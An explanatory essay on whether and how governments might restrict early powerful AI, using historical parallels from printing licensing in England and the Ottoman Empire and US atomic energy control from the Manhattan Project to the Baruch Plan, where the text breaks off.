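# State restriction of early powerful AI and its effect on existing power structures

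## What restricting an early powerful AI would mean, and why people disagree about whether it would happen

Governments have tried to restrict powerful technologies for centuries, and many people expect them to do the same with artificial intelligence. Suppose a company trains an AI system that can break into most of the world's computer networks, or do the work of several thousand researchers, before any other company has one. Someone has to decide who may use it, whether that is any paying customer, a short list of approved organisations, the armed forces, or nobody. The company could decide alone, as it would for any other product, or the government could decide for it. Whoever decides gains a good deal of power over everyone else, including other parts of the government.

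*Early powerful AI* means the first AI systems able to change military, economic or political outcomes on a national scale, while few actors have them. The number of actors matters because a system that everyone has may still change the world, but it gives nobody an advantage over others and leaves a government little to restrict. Such a system would most likely come from a *frontier model*, a general-purpose AI model at or near the best capability existing at the time. A trained model consists of a long list of numbers, its *weights*, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run it. *Compute* usually means the specialised chips and data centres that developers need to train and run models. An *open-weight model* is one whose developer has published the weights for anyone to download.

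A *state restriction* is any limit, binding in law or in practice, that a government sets on who may build, hold, use or release a technology. Limits that bind in practice include requests that a firm could legally refuse but would not dare to. Restriction works against *diffusion*, the spread of a technology to people and states beyond its first holders. Both can change the *power structure*, which is the lasting arrangement of who can make others comply, whether within a state, between states and firms, or among states.

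### What a state can restrict

A government can aim at compute, weights, access, published knowledge or people, and its chances differ a lot from one to the next.

Compute is the most physical target, and officials can find data centres because they are large, use a lot of electricity and mostly belong to a handful of companies. Model weights are much harder to control because they are a computer file. A thief or a careless employee could leak them with a single copy, and a state cannot recall a file once thousands of people have downloaded it.

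Access is easier to manage while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Users of most frontier models send requests to those servers, and the developer can cut off any user within minutes. It can also limit access to *trusted partners*, organisations allowed to use a restricted model before, or instead of, the public. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, did this in 2026 with a model named Mythos, which it made available only to selected technology companies and organisations responsible for critical software. Anthropic chose this restriction itself, but a government could require the same thing.

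Knowledge and people are the oldest targets of state restriction. A state can classify research, review papers before publication, or use *export controls*, which are legal limits on passing goods, software or technical knowledge to foreigners, including those inside the country. American biotechnology has been subject to such rules for two decades. After someone mailed anthrax spores to politicians and journalists in 2001, Congress restricted visas for foreign researchers in the field and limited what their American colleagues could share with them.

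### Four degrees of control

Control can also be light or heavy. *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a mid-2026 analysis in the Cairo Review, describes a sequence of stages a government might pass through.

The lightest restriction is *visibility*, which means the government knows what firms are building. In 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president direct industry for national defence, to make developers of powerful models report their safety tests and large computing clusters. *Conditional permission* goes further by giving the government a say in what a firm may release and to whom. Its strictest form is *licensing*, which forbids an activity until a public authority permits it. A government can also step in case by case, as the United States did in June 2026 when it restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model.

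Under *operational integration*, the state and the firm work inside each other's organisations. For example, Anthropic has placed software engineers in the National Security Agency (NSA) to help with cyber operations. The NSA spies on foreign networks and protects American government ones. The heaviest degree is *ownership*. Full *nationalisation* means the state takes ownership and command of a private firm or industry. No government has done this to a leading AI developer. The nearest American precedent is the Trump administration's partial stake in the chipmaker Intel.

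### The argument for expecting tight control

People who expect governments to take charge of early powerful AI usually rely on four premises, whether or not they spell them out:

1. Such AI matters greatly for national security.
2. Officials notice this in time.
3. They have the means to impose control.
4. Rivalry with other states pushes them to use those means.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines far more capable than people, the philosopher Nick Bostrom predicted that once prestigious scientists came to believe such a machine was close, the major intelligence agencies would probably start to monitor the people working on it, and any project that made enough progress "could then be promptly nationalized". He thought a government would find it fairly easy to follow the few best-funded projects and much harder to stop all work everywhere, which is a reason to take over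 the leading project. Mark Carrigan's *Nick Bostrom’s curiously exaggerated expectations of government regulation of AI* (2023) quotes the passage and calls it politically naive, mainly because Bostrom seemed to assume that technology firms stood outside the national security apparatus. The criticism is fair, but it does not make state control less likely. If firms already work closely with the agencies, a government has less need to seize them and more ways to get what it wants.

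*Soft nationalisation* is the growing use of rules, contracts, security demands and pressure to give the state control over AI firms that remain privately owned. Those who expect this outcome argue that governments want early use of the best models for defence and intelligence, a veto over dangerous releases, and some assurance that rivals will not get the technology, and can get all of this without owning the companies. They expect officials to add measures gradually as their worries grow, with full nationalisation as a last resort. The Cairo Review judges that the United States is already on this path and expects the leading developers to end up resembling defence contractors, privately owned but with security clearances, classified work and an obligation to put the government first in a crisis.

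Sceptics answer that states are too slow, too divided or too dependent on the firms to restrict an early powerful AI. New laws take years, while new models arrive every few months. Agencies disagree about who is in charge, and the people who understand the systems work for the companies. These objections challenge different premises, and some weaken the case for expecting restriction more than others.

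### How well the premises hold

It is now hard to dispute that the most capable models matter for security. Anthropic reports that Mythos outperforms people at some tasks in cyber security and attack planning, and according to press reports in June 2026, the NSA was using it to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. As The Cairo Review observes, a firm that withholds a model from the public for security reasons has already accepted that some capabilities are too consequential for an ordinary product launch.

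It is less clear how much of the industry a government would need to control. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in Situational Awareness' *IV. The Project* that AI will be a decisive military technology and that the government will respond as it did to the atomic bomb. A reply to him, *An AI Manhattan Project is not inevitable*, agrees that a government would fight to lock everyone else out if AI were a single oracle and army that performed any task on command. But it argues that AI may instead be an input to thousands of products, each of which also needs its own tools, infrastructure and local knowledge. The government could then guard its military uses and leave the rest of the industry alone. A model that finds software flaws doesn't fit neatly into either picture, because a bank patching its own systems needs the same skill as an agency breaking into someone else's.

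The value of controlling early AI also depends on how fast the technology spreads. In a guest comment in *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), a reading-group summary of Bostrom's chapter on the subject, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that new technologies usually spread before a small group can use them to dominate. He estimated that AI would have to make a team with a billion-dollar budget roughly 10,000 times more productive before the team could outcompete the rest of the world. A 1,000-fold gain would give it the equivalent of a trillion dollars, which is still less than the world's armed forces command. One reader objected that a group need not match the world economy if it can overpower the part that matters, such as the armies. Leading developers also now spend far more than a billion dollars a year, so they would need a smaller gain. Christiano's estimate therefore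 makes sudden dominance by a small firm look unlikely but does not rule it out. He also thought that a firm that did become economically dominant would be more likely to have its assets taken by force than to take the world's resources for itself, which is close to what Bostrom expected from a different starting point.

Bostrom himself had doubts about whether states would notice powerful AI in time to restrict it. In 2014 he saw little sign that intelligence agencies were looking for promising AI projects, and he conceded that firms and academics might resist any suggestion that their research was dangerous. He also thought AI was hard to monitor because it "requires only a personal computer". This no longer holds for frontier models, which need enormous data centres, and officials in several countries now follow their makers closely. Aschenbrenner expects a frightening demonstration, such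 as a model that hacks critical systems unaided, to convince anyone who still has doubts.

But it is easier to recognize that AI matters than to recognize when a particular model warrants restriction. In the Fable 5 case, public reporting suggests that Amazon's cloud business alerted officials to a way around the model's safeguards. A government that learns of problems from a company's business partners has limited ability to detect them itself. A developer can also use a new system internally for some time before anyone outside tests it.

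American officials have many legal tools for restricting AI, including the Defense Production Act, export controls, secrecy classification and government purchasing. Outright seizure, however, would raise questions of compensation, liability, intellectual property and constitutional law that courts could take years to settle. The sceptics' point about division also has some force. According to The Cairo Review, cloud companies, developers, intelligence agencies and White House officials largely improvised a procedure in June 2026. They still reached a decision quickly. Confusion over authority seems more likely to make state action erratic than to prevent it.

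The more serious obstacle is that governments depend on companies to develop new models. A government can order a company to hand over an existing model, but an order isn't enough to produce the next one. China's government has far more leverage over its companies than the US government has over its own, yet even it must worry that a lab run by bureaucrats would lose its best researchers and fall behind, however much compute it received.

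Competition between states pushes governments to act, but not always towards restriction. Fear of China gives an American official good reason to keep weights out of Chinese hands and to get models to the military early, but also a reason to leave American developers alone so that they move faster. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 reflects both concerns. It has no licensing requirement, but it includes a voluntary 30-day arrangement under which developers can let the government examine a model before release. Another argument against restriction is that foreign customers who see Washington interrupt access to an American model may prefer a Chinese open-weight one that nobody can switch off. Restriction in one country also encourages restriction in the other, because officials in each tend to treat the other's dealings with its AI firms as preparation for war and respond by tightening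 control over their own.

Together, the premises give good reason to expect governments to watch developers, seek early access and block some releases. They do not establish that governments will take ownership, or that any of these measures will contain the technology for long. The Cairo Review names four developments that could lead Washington to go further: a model that crosses a widely recognised danger threshold, a leap in capability that officials discover too late, military dependence on frontier models, and a shock from abroad such as a Chinese breakthrough.

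### How influence shifts as a technology matures

Jade Leung's Oxford doctoral thesis, *Who will govern artificial intelligence?* (2019), models the state's strength as changing over time, whereas the argument so far treats it as fixed. Leung studies what she calls strategic general purpose technologies, which have many uses, great economic value and serious consequences for national security. The state, firms and researchers compete over these technologies. The state wants growth, military strength and protection from harm, firms want profit, and researchers want to pursue research, preferably in the open.

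In the first phase, emergence, the state pays for most of the research because private investors find the technology too uncertain. During commercialisation, private money comes in, companies multiply and the technology spreads across borders. In the last phase, a few large firms come to dominate and their conflicts with the state intensify, often after an accident or a case of misuse has frightened the public. Each source of influence changes differently across these phases.

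| Source of influence | Early on | As the technology matures |
|---|---|---|
| Research money | Mainly the state | Mainly firms |
| Ability to innovate | Mainly researchers, and some state laboratories | Mainly firms |
| Power to make law | The state, with few products or companies to regulate | The state, with more targets and more will to act |
| Public concern | A weak constraint | A stronger constraint on firms and the state, which researchers can sometimes use |

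The state is in the awkward position of both depending on firms and restricting them more than it used to. Researchers are worse off because companies take over the innovation and the law increasingly limits what scientists may share and with whom.

Leung checked the model against American aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography. It fitted well on the movement of money and skill towards firms, and in all three fields the government tried harder over time to stop companies from spreading the technology. The model fitted poorly on public concern. Aerospace firms, for instance, rarely faced protests over military work, because people saw such work as their business. Aerospace fitted the model worst overall. Leung's explanation is that aerospace firms cannot survive without government contracts, which gives the state much more power over them than it has over firms in other fields. All the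 cases come from one country, and Leung refined the model partly in response to them, so their fit is weaker evidence than if she had fixed the model beforehand.

AI began as a civilian technology, and Leung predicted in 2019 that the state would turn to export controls and other legal limits to control it. Leung expected these to have limited success with software. Leung also predicted that AI firms would split into those willing to work for defence and those unwilling, and that researchers, who seemed powerful at the time, would lose influence.

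The last prediction went against the mood of the time. In 2018, more than 4,000 Google employees had signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen had resigned. Google let the contract lapse. But Anduril, a young defence company, began working on Maven, and Amazon kept selling facial recognition to government agencies despite its employees' objections. Leung expected more outcomes like Amazon's.

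She also acknowledged that AI might break the pattern, either because AI firms could grow richer and more powerful than any firms before them, or because tension with China could let the state direct the industry far more effectively than it did with earlier technologies. The division into willing and unwilling firms already looks too simple, because Anthropic deployed Claude in classified settings but refused to let it be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The predictions are best treated as hypotheses.

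### Why power rests on cooperation

Google's employees had influence because Google needed them. Governments, on a larger scale, need soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry out decisions, workers to turn up and taxpayers to pay. Any of these groups can refuse, or comply so slowly that it amounts to refusal, which gives rulers a reason to bargain with them. Constitutions and courts work in large part because enough of these people will not cooperate with someone who ignores constitutional limits or court rulings. The Maven case also shows that refusal works poorly when a replacement is available.

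If an early powerful AI can do the work of several thousand analysts or clerks, whoever controls it needs the consent of that many fewer people. Bostrom recognized part of this. KatjaGrace records that he thought a leading project's advantage could last longer if AI helped solve loyalty problems, and that he distinguished the number of people who work on a project from the number who control it. Under a strict state restriction, both numbers could be small.

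A restriction can disturb the power structure if it fails and new groups get a capability the state meant to keep from them, or if it succeeds and leaves the capability with a few people who no longer need much help from anyone else. An account of any restriction, whether on printing presses, uranium, encryption software or frontier models, should therefore cover what the state restricted, how it did so, whether the restriction held, and who gained or lost power.

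## Printing in England and the Ottoman Empire, 1450 to 1730

Johann Gutenberg began printing with movable type in Mainz, Germany, around 1450. By 1500 Europe's printers had produced nearly eight million books, perhaps more than its scribes had copied in the previous thousand years, and the price of a book fell by about 85 per cent. *Printing and Protestants* (Rubin, 2011) takes these figures from earlier historians. A critic of the king or the Church could now reach thousands of readers.

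English and Ottoman rulers wanted cheap books but did not want critics to use the press. English monarchs let a guild run the trade and required printers to get approval for what they printed. Ottoman sultans allowed their Jewish and Armenian subjects to print in their own alphabets, but did not officially approve a press for Turkish, which used the Arabic script, until 1727.

### The English Crown and the Stationers

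The Stationers' Company was a London guild of booksellers, bookbinders and later printers. After Queen Mary gave it a royal charter in 1557, only its members, or people with special permission from the Crown, could print anything for sale in England. Members needed a licence from the Company's wardens for each book, and entering the book in the Company's register gave them the sole right to print it. The charter also let the Company search houses for seditious or heretical books, as the Folger Shakespeare Library notes.

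Deazley (2008), in *Commentary on the Stationers' Royal Charter 1557*, doubts that censorship was the charter's main purpose, although it looks like a simple bargain in which the Stationers' Company got a monopoly in return for policing the press. The guild had asked for a charter as early as 1542, for the same commercial reasons as any other trade. Elizabeth, a Protestant, later confirmed Mary's charter with its promise to defend Catholic doctrine still in it. The Company still describes the charter as the work of monarchs keen to control a subversive technology.

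Few books went before a censor in these years. Elizabeth gave church commissioners the job of licensing books in 1559, but the Company's register for 1557 to 1571 records only about fifty official licences among 1,600 entries. When her government suppressed a book, it usually did so by proclamation after the book was already on sale.

The bargain became more substantial once the Company's leading members needed it. By 1577 London had nearly 200 printers, but Elizabeth had given about ten men the sole right to print the most profitable books, such as Bibles, law books and school grammars. Poorer printers led by John Wolfe printed some of these books anyway and argued that anyone could lawfully print any lawful book. Wolfe went to prison for saying so, then gave way in return for membership of the Company and a share in one of the monopolies.

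*Commentary on Star Chamber Decree 1586* (Deazley, 2008) describes how the privileged printers then used the Crown's fears to protect their business. In May 1586 they told the queen's council that heresy and treason would spread if every man could print, and that letting only "knowne men" print would prevent this. The next month the Star Chamber, a royal court of councillors and judges, issued a decree that gave them much of what they wanted. It confined presses to London, Oxford and Cambridge, kept the newest ones idle until the number of printers had fallen, and let the Company's wardens seize and smash an offender's equipment. The share of register entries with official approval also rose, from 3 per cent in the 1560s to 42 per cent in the 1580s.

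A further decree in 1637, reproduced in Rushworth's *The Star Chamber on printing, 1637*, named the twenty master printers who could operate in addition to those of the king and the universities. Most could keep two presses, and each had to pledge £300 that he would print nothing unlicensed. Anyone who set up an illegal press faced the pillory and a whipping. The decree lasted four years, until Parliament abolished the Star Chamber in 1641, shortly before the civil war. Parliament then made its own licensing rules.

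Charles II, restored to the throne in 1660, told the House of Commons that too much liberty of the press had helped cause the rebellion against his father. Parliament responded with the Licensing Act of 1662 (full text in British History Online, *An Act for preventing the frequent Abuses in printing*). Under the Act, judges approved law books, secretaries of state approved history and politics, and the Archbishop of Canterbury and the Bishop of London approved nearly everything else. A licenser could keep a copy of the manuscript to make sure the printer changed nothing after approval.

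The Act also required carpenters, smiths and founders to tell the Stationers whom the work was for before building a press, forging ironwork for one or casting type. It restored the limits of twenty master printers and four type founders. It barred printers from the trade for three years for a first offence and for life for a second.

Even so, the government had doubts about the Stationers' Company, which enforced the rules. Roger L'Estrange, who supervised the press for the Crown from 1663, thought printers and booksellers were the most likely to undermine them. *Commentary on the Licensing Act 1662* (Deazley, 2008) describes his relations with the Company as fractious. The 1662 Act also let royal messengers carry out searches, so the state no longer depended on the Stationers alone.

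The English experience suggests that a state with few inspectors may recruit private firms to enforce a restriction and reward them with protection from competition. A government deciding which AI developers may release their models could be tempted to do the same. Firms recruited this way have most reason to enforce the rules that protect their own sales. The Stationers had much more interest in catching a man who pirated a profitable schoolbook than a colleague who printed a popular attack on a bishop.

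### Why the Licensing Act lapsed

The Act was temporary, so Parliament had to keep renewing it. It lapsed in 1679, returned in 1685 and came up for renewal again in 1695. The Commons left it out of the list of laws to be renewed, but the Lords put it back. British History Online's *House of Commons Journal Volume 11* records that on 17 April the Commons approved eighteen reasons for refusing to renew it.

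Most of the reasons concern trade and badly drafted rules. The Stationers had a monopoly on most of the classical authors, so scholars paid high prices for poor editions and could not import better ones. Imported books had to wait at the London customs house until a learned man and a member of the Stationers' Company came to inspect them, and could rot in the meantime. Customs officers were not allowed to open a package of books without these inspectors, but they could not know that it held books until they opened it. One clause exempted a single printer, John Streater, from the Act.

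The Commons also objected that the Act banned "offensive" books without defining them, which under the recently deposed Catholic king, James II, could have meant books against Catholicism. They complained about searches of private houses. They also said the Act had failed in its purpose, because it set no penalty of its own for seditious books and left their authors to the ordinary courts, which could punish them without it.

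Edward Clarke, the member who reported these reasons, was a close friend of the philosopher John Locke, who had written a critique of the Act the year before. Locke mentioned the liberty to print, but he directed most of his anger at the "lazy, ignorant Company of Stationers". Deazley concludes that commercial complaints did more to end licensing than support for free speech did. The Stationers' monopoly had made them willing to enforce licensing, but it had also turned scholars, booksellers outside London and printers without privileges against them.

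The Lords gave way on 18 April, and the Act expired in May. Many politicians still wanted to control the press, and the archive Primary Sources on Copyright counts at least thirteen attempts over the next ten years to bring back some form of regulation. None restored licensing before publication. In 1710 Parliament gave the book trade a copyright law, so the Stationers recovered some protection for their property but not their old control of the press.

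### The Ottoman Empire and the disputed ban

Nobody has produced either of the two edicts said to have banned printing in Arabic characters in the Ottoman Empire. Many histories say that Sultan Bayezid II issued the ban in 1485 and that his son Selim I renewed it in 1515, with death as the penalty. *The Political Economy of Mass Printing* (Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin, 2010) traces the doubts back to 1916, when a Turkish scholar replied to a colleague who had mentioned such an edict. He wrote that the colleague could not have seen it because the Ottoman archives held no edicts from before 1553.

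Schwartz argues in *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* (2017) that the story that the sultans banned printing began as a rumour in early modern Europe, which Ottoman writers picked up in the nineteenth century and later historians repeated. She says that European scholars had assumed printing would transform any society and looked for a reason the Ottomans had not used it (quoted in Marginal Revolution, *Did Ottoman Sultans ban print?*, 2023).

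Coşgel and colleagues accept that the edicts are doubtful but still think that some severe restriction existed. Jewish immigrants from Spain and Portugal opened a press in Istanbul in 1493 and Armenians did so in the 1560s, both on condition that they avoid Arabic characters. When İbrahim Müteferrika wanted to print in Turkish in the 1720s, he wrote a treatise on the benefits of printing and asked Sultan Ahmed III for permission. The sultan declared in his edict that printing would be "unveiled like a bride" and never hidden again, which suggests that printing in Turkish had not already been allowed.

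This is reasonable evidence that a Muslim printer needed permission and could not count on getting it, but it does not show that a ban was the main reason for the delay. Titleman's *Mobility, Change, and A Shared History* lists other explanations, including opposition from scribes, the difficulty of setting Arabic type and a lack of buyers. The last of these has some support. If a ban had been holding back a large demand for books, printing should have grown quickly once the sultan permitted it in 1727, but according to Ayalon's *The Arabic Print Revolution*, it began in earnest only in the following century.

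### Why a ruler might block a useful technology

The Ottoman sultans restricted printing in some form, but they adopted gunpowder weapons quickly. Coşgel and colleagues explain the difference through legitimacy, by which they mean people's willingness to accept a ruler and pay his taxes. Muslim scholars gave the sultan much of his legitimacy. They delivered Friday sermons in his name, and a chief jurist in the sixteenth century ruled that a tithe, nominally a tenth of the harvest, could lawfully rise to half. The scholars' influence depended on their control of learning, which passed from teacher to student by word of mouth. Cheap printed books would have weakened that influence by letting people learn without a scholar. Guns, by contrast, strengthened the sultan's army and made taxes easier to collect.

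The argument has a simple mathematical form. Let θ stand for how productively people may use a new technology, where θ = 1 means that the ruler forbids it and θ* is the use that makes the country richest. Output is S₀θ, so it grows with use. The ruler's share of output is β₀e^(γθ), where γ is positive if the technology strengthens his legitimacy and negative if it weakens it. His revenue is the product of the two:

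R(θ) = β₀S₀ · θ · e^(γθ)

If γ is above −1/θ*, the growth in output outweighs any loss of legitimacy, and the ruler allows the technology freely. If γ lies between −1 and −1/θ*, revenue peaks at θ = −1/γ, so he allows it only up to that point. If γ is below −1, his best choice is to ban it. Suppose free use would triple output, so θ* is 3. A ruler with γ = −0.2 allows printing freely, one with γ = −0.5 stops its spread once output has doubled, and one with γ = −1.2 bans it.

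Enforcement also costs money, which helps to explain why the Ottoman rule was based on the alphabet a book used. An official could see at a glance whether a book was in Arabic characters, whereas an English licenser had to read it. The rule also did not apply to the Hebrew and Armenian books that posed little threat to Muslim scholars. Coşgel and colleagues think the sultans relented in the eighteenth century because the scholars had lost influence and local notables had become a more important source of support. They argue that European rulers already relied less on the Church when printing arrived and so had little reason to stop it. England seems closer to the middle case, since the Crown wanted a printing trade but had bishops check what it produced.

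The theory's weakness is that nobody has measured γ, so a historian can always infer whether a technology threatened a ruler's legitimacy from whether the ruler banned it. The contrast with gunpowder makes the theory more convincing, but a shortage of book buyers would also explain why the Ottomans adopted guns and not presses. The theory is most useful as a reminder that a ruler may reject a technology that would enrich the country if it would also weaken the people who keep him in power.

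### Evidence that printing moved power

The sultans had some reason to worry about printing. Martin Luther published his criticisms of the Catholic Church in 1517, and by 1520 his writings had sold more than 300,000 copies. In some northern German cities, merchants who had money but little say in government took up the new faith to challenge the people in charge, and some city councillors hoped to seize Church property. The Church had not foreseen the danger and was one of the printers' biggest early customers, using their presses for indulgences, the pardons for sin that Luther attacked.

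It is harder to show that printing caused any of this. Printers went to rich cities with many readers, and such places might have turned Protestant anyway. In *Printing and Protestants*, the published version of the 2011 paper, Rubin (2014) therefore uses each city's distance from Mainz to predict which cities got presses. Gutenberg and his assistants had a monopoly for about a decade, and the craft then spread outwards, so nearby cities were more likely to get a press early. Rubin then tests whether the cities predicted to have presses were more likely to become Protestant. This removes the influence of wealth and literacy if, as he assumes, distance from Mainz had no other effect on a city's religion.

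He finds that a city with at least one press by 1500 was at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1600. In the earlier draft, the effect was 52.1 points in 1530, 43.6 in 1560 and 28.7 in 1600. An early press seems to have mattered most while the Reformation was first spreading, and politics mattered more for whether it lasted.

In 2011, the economist Jeremiah Dittmar used the same method to study whether cities with early presses grew faster. Rubin reports that Dittmar found printing contributed to growth, even after controlling for distance from Wittenberg, Luther's town. That distance is a rough measure of Protestant influence, which might itself have made cities grow. A larger city has more power relative to its neighbours and its prince, but growth alone doesn't show who gained power inside it.

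Both studies depend on distance from Mainz, and Zhao (2023), in *Rethinking "Distance From"*, argues that such measures are unreliable. Neighbouring cities tend to resemble each other, so distance from almost any point can appear to predict what they do. When Zhao replaced Wittenberg with other cities in a similar study of Protestantism, she got similar results, and in simulations distance often looked significant even when an idea had spread from somewhere else. She also found that among the 63 cities that printed Luther between 1517 and 1530, those closer to Wittenberg did not start sooner. She thinks the same objection applies to Mainz. Boerner, Rubin and Severgnini (2021), in *A time to print, a time to reform*, again find that the press encouraged Protestantism, but their study appears to use the Mainz measure too, so it does little to answer her objection.

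Zhao's criticism casts doubt more on the size of the effect than on its existence. Her own evidence shows that printers in Basel, at the edge of the Holy Roman Empire, published Luther within two months of his first protest. Printing very probably helped Luther's supporters take power from the Church, but the 29-point figure is much less certain than its precision suggests.

### Production moved abroad

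A country's restrictions on printing could not stop printers abroad. Mary I complained in 1558 that heretical books were arriving daily from overseas. The 1637 decree and the 1662 Act both banned the import of English-language books printed abroad, which suggests that people were importing them.

*Commentary on Star Chamber Decree 1637* (Deazley, 2008) cites the historian Cyndia Clegg, who counted an average of 31 continental imprints a year in the five years before 1621, 59 in 1621, and an average of 46 a year over the next three years. English restrictions were one cause of the increase. Another was a war in central Europe, which created a huge demand for news. Printers in England also published more news, but foreign presses could meet the demand without an English bishop's approval.

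The Ottoman restriction on printing also had gaps. Printers in Italy and Paris produced books in Arabic type long before Müteferrika did, and in 1588 the sultan gave two Italian merchants permission to import books. Before the eighteenth century, the only printed books in Arabic script in the empire came from abroad. Within the empire, a press in Aleppo began printing Christian works in Arabic in 1706, two decades before Müteferrika got his permission.

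When the English Act lapsed, foreign books and newspapers flooded in, along with pamphlets from outside London, according to EBSCO. Restriction in one territory probably shifts production to another when the product is easy to carry and someone abroad has the skill to make it. The restricting state then has to control imports as well as producers, which is why the Archbishop of Canterbury became responsible for having bales of books opened at the port of London.

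## Atomic energy in the United States, 1942 to 1979

The United States government built the first atomic bombs in secret between 1942 and 1945, then established what was probably the most complete monopoly a democracy has held over a new technology. English monarchs had left much of the policing of the press to a guild of printers, but the American government itself owned the finished weapons and nearly everything needed to build more, including the factories and materials. Congress also made it a crime to pass on certain facts about the weapons and their production, even facts the government had never possessed.

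The monopoly was easier to hold because the material for a bomb is hard to make. An atomic bomb releases energy by splitting heavy atoms in a chain reaction, and it needs *fissile material*, usually uranium-235 or plutonium. Less than one per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, and separating it takes enormous plants. Plutonium hardly exists in nature, so a country has to make it in a nuclear reactor and extract it chemically. Anyone who wants a bomb therefore needs uranium ore and factories that are expensive to build and hard to hide.

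### The Manhattan Project

Scientists restricted atomic research before the government did. According to Quist's *Security Classification of Information*, Leo Szilard, a Hungarian-born physicist at Columbia University, began asking colleagues in February 1939 not to publish their results so that Nazi Germany could not use them. He failed at first, partly because of poor communication with the leading French laboratory. But in 1940 physicists in the United States withheld several papers, and that June a committee of scientists began reviewing papers on nuclear fission before publication. The government had shown little interest. An admiral who attended one meeting suggested that the scientists impose whatever censorship they thought necessary.

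One of the unpublished papers reported that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made similar measurements, got them wrong and relied on heavy water instead, which they never had enough of. Publication might have corrected their mistake, so this early secrecy may have slowed the German programme considerably, and it did very little harm.

The Army took over in June 1942 and soon put General Leslie Groves in charge of what became the Manhattan Project. Private organisations did much of the work under contract. The chemical company DuPont, for example, built and ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford in Washington state, and the University of California ran the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos. The government owned the sites, and for the first time its secrecy rules covered large numbers of company and university employees.

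Groves insisted on *compartmentalisation*, which meant that people learned only what they needed for their own jobs. Many scientists later blamed the Army for this rule, but Quist traces it to a civilian research committee under the engineer Vannevar Bush, which adopted it in 1940 to persuade the armed forces that academics could keep secrets. The rule delayed the project at least once. It also allegedly came close to causing an accidental chain reaction at the Oak Ridge uranium plant, because staff in one part of the project did not know what others had learned.

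Compartmentalisation also meant that few people, even at the top of government, knew what the project was for until the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945. Harry Truman, the vice-president, learned the details only after Franklin Roosevelt's death made him president that April.

### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

After the war, Congress had to decide who would control what the Manhattan Project had built. The Army backed a bill that would have left the armed forces with a large say. Many of the project's scientists campaigned against it, and Congress instead passed a rival bill from Senator Brien McMahon, which became the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. The act stated that the effects of civilian atomic energy on society, the economy and politics could not yet be known, and it imposed very tight controls.

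The Act created an Atomic Energy Commission of five full-time members, whom the president chose and the Senate confirmed. The Army had to hand over its bombs, plants, patents and documents to the Commission. A committee of officers could object to the Commission's decisions on military matters. If the secretary of war or the navy agreed with the officers, he could take the dispute to the president, whose decision was final.

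The Commission became the only lawful owner of fissile material in the country and of every plant that could produce it in quantity. Companies could run these plants under contract if they accepted frequent inspections and did not subcontract without permission. Research facilities could be privately owned if they were too small to make enough material for a bomb within a reasonable time. The Commission could lend fissile material to researchers and doctors, but never enough for any one applicant to make a weapon. Uranium ore could remain private property, but anyone who moved or sold it after mining needed a licence. Congress had strictly controlled the points at which a bomb-maker would need something large or rare, so it could be less strict elsewhere.

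Civilian uses of atomic energy needed a licence. Before issuing any, the Commission had to report to the president and Congress on the likely social, economic and international effects, then wait until Congress had been in session for ninety days. It also had to refuse or attach conditions to any licence that might help create a monopoly, whereas the English Crown had used licensing to protect one. Private nuclear power was impossible in practice because reactors that burn uranium make plutonium, and the Act did not allow a licensee to produce fissile material as a by-product.

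Congress also abolished patents on inventions useful only for weapons or for producing fissile material, and paid compensation to anyone who already held one. Inventors had to report such discoveries to the Commission, generally within sixty days. If an invention was essential to civilian atomic energy, its owner could keep the patent, but the Commission could let other licensed firms use it for a reasonable royalty. (Secrecy orders on inventions in other fields came under separate laws.)

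The Act's most unusual provision made a category of information secret from the moment someone thought of it, unless the Commission released it. Normally a document becomes secret when an official decides that it should be. The category, called *restricted data*, covered "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons", the production of fissile material and its use to generate power. Lawyers and officials came to call such information "born classified". The rule applied even to people who did not work for the government. According to Quist, a physicist could in theory produce restricted data alone at home and then lack the clearance to possess it.

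McMahon's first draft would have left basic science free and restricted only technical information, but Congress could not find a workable line between them. News of Soviet spying in the United States and Canada in early 1946 also increased support for tighter restrictions. The final Act allowed the death penalty, if a jury recommended it, for passing on restricted data with intent to injure the United States. It also required the FBI to investigate nearly everyone who wanted access to the data.

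### Why Congress let private industry in

By the early 1950s, American companies wanted to build nuclear power stations but could neither own a reactor nor see most of the relevant research. In 1951 the Commission had begun letting a few of them form teams to study classified material, and there were eighteen such teams by the end of 1954. President Eisenhower also wanted to share civilian technology with friendly countries, as he had offered to do in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations in December 1953. Congress therefore replaced the 1946 Act in August 1954.

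The new law, the U.S. Congress' *Public Law 703* (1954), set up construction permits, licences, hearings and court review under which companies could own and run reactors. The government owned the reactors' fuel until 1964. Restricted data was still secret from the moment it was created, but the Commission could now release any that posed no "undue risk", whereas before it had to be sure that publication would do no harm. In 1955 it began giving companies permits to see secret data for ordinary business purposes.

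According to Quist, these rules reflect a change in Congress's assumptions. In 1946 Congress believed that helping a country build reactors meant helping it build bombs. In 1954 it accepted that risk and relied on *safeguards*, checks meant to detect the diversion of material to weapons. That risk materialized in 1974, when India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied and that used American heavy water.

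The full monopoly lasted eight years. The government kept the weapons and the power to refuse a licence, but gave up exclusive ownership of reactors because this was holding back an industry that officials wanted. The Commission then had to both promote and regulate nuclear power. Congress did not end this conflict until 1974, when it split the agency in two.

### The Baruch Plan

Control over American companies could not stop other countries from building bombs. In March 1946, while Congress was debating McMahon's bill, a group under Dean Acheson of the State Department and the public administrator David Lilienthal proposed that no country should own the dangerous parts of the industry. An International Atomic Development Authority would take over all uranium mining, processing and enrichment, and would license the safer activities that countries could run themselves (Carnegie Endowment,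 2005). Any national enrichment plant would break the rules, so inspectors would not have to work out what it was for.

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier who had advised earlier presidents, to present the idea to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, a body of twelve countries. Baruch made it tougher. His speech of 14 June 1946, which appears in full in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), set out these terms:

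- The Authority would own or manage every atomic activity that could threaten world security, bring uranium and thorium supplies under its control, and license and inspect everything else.
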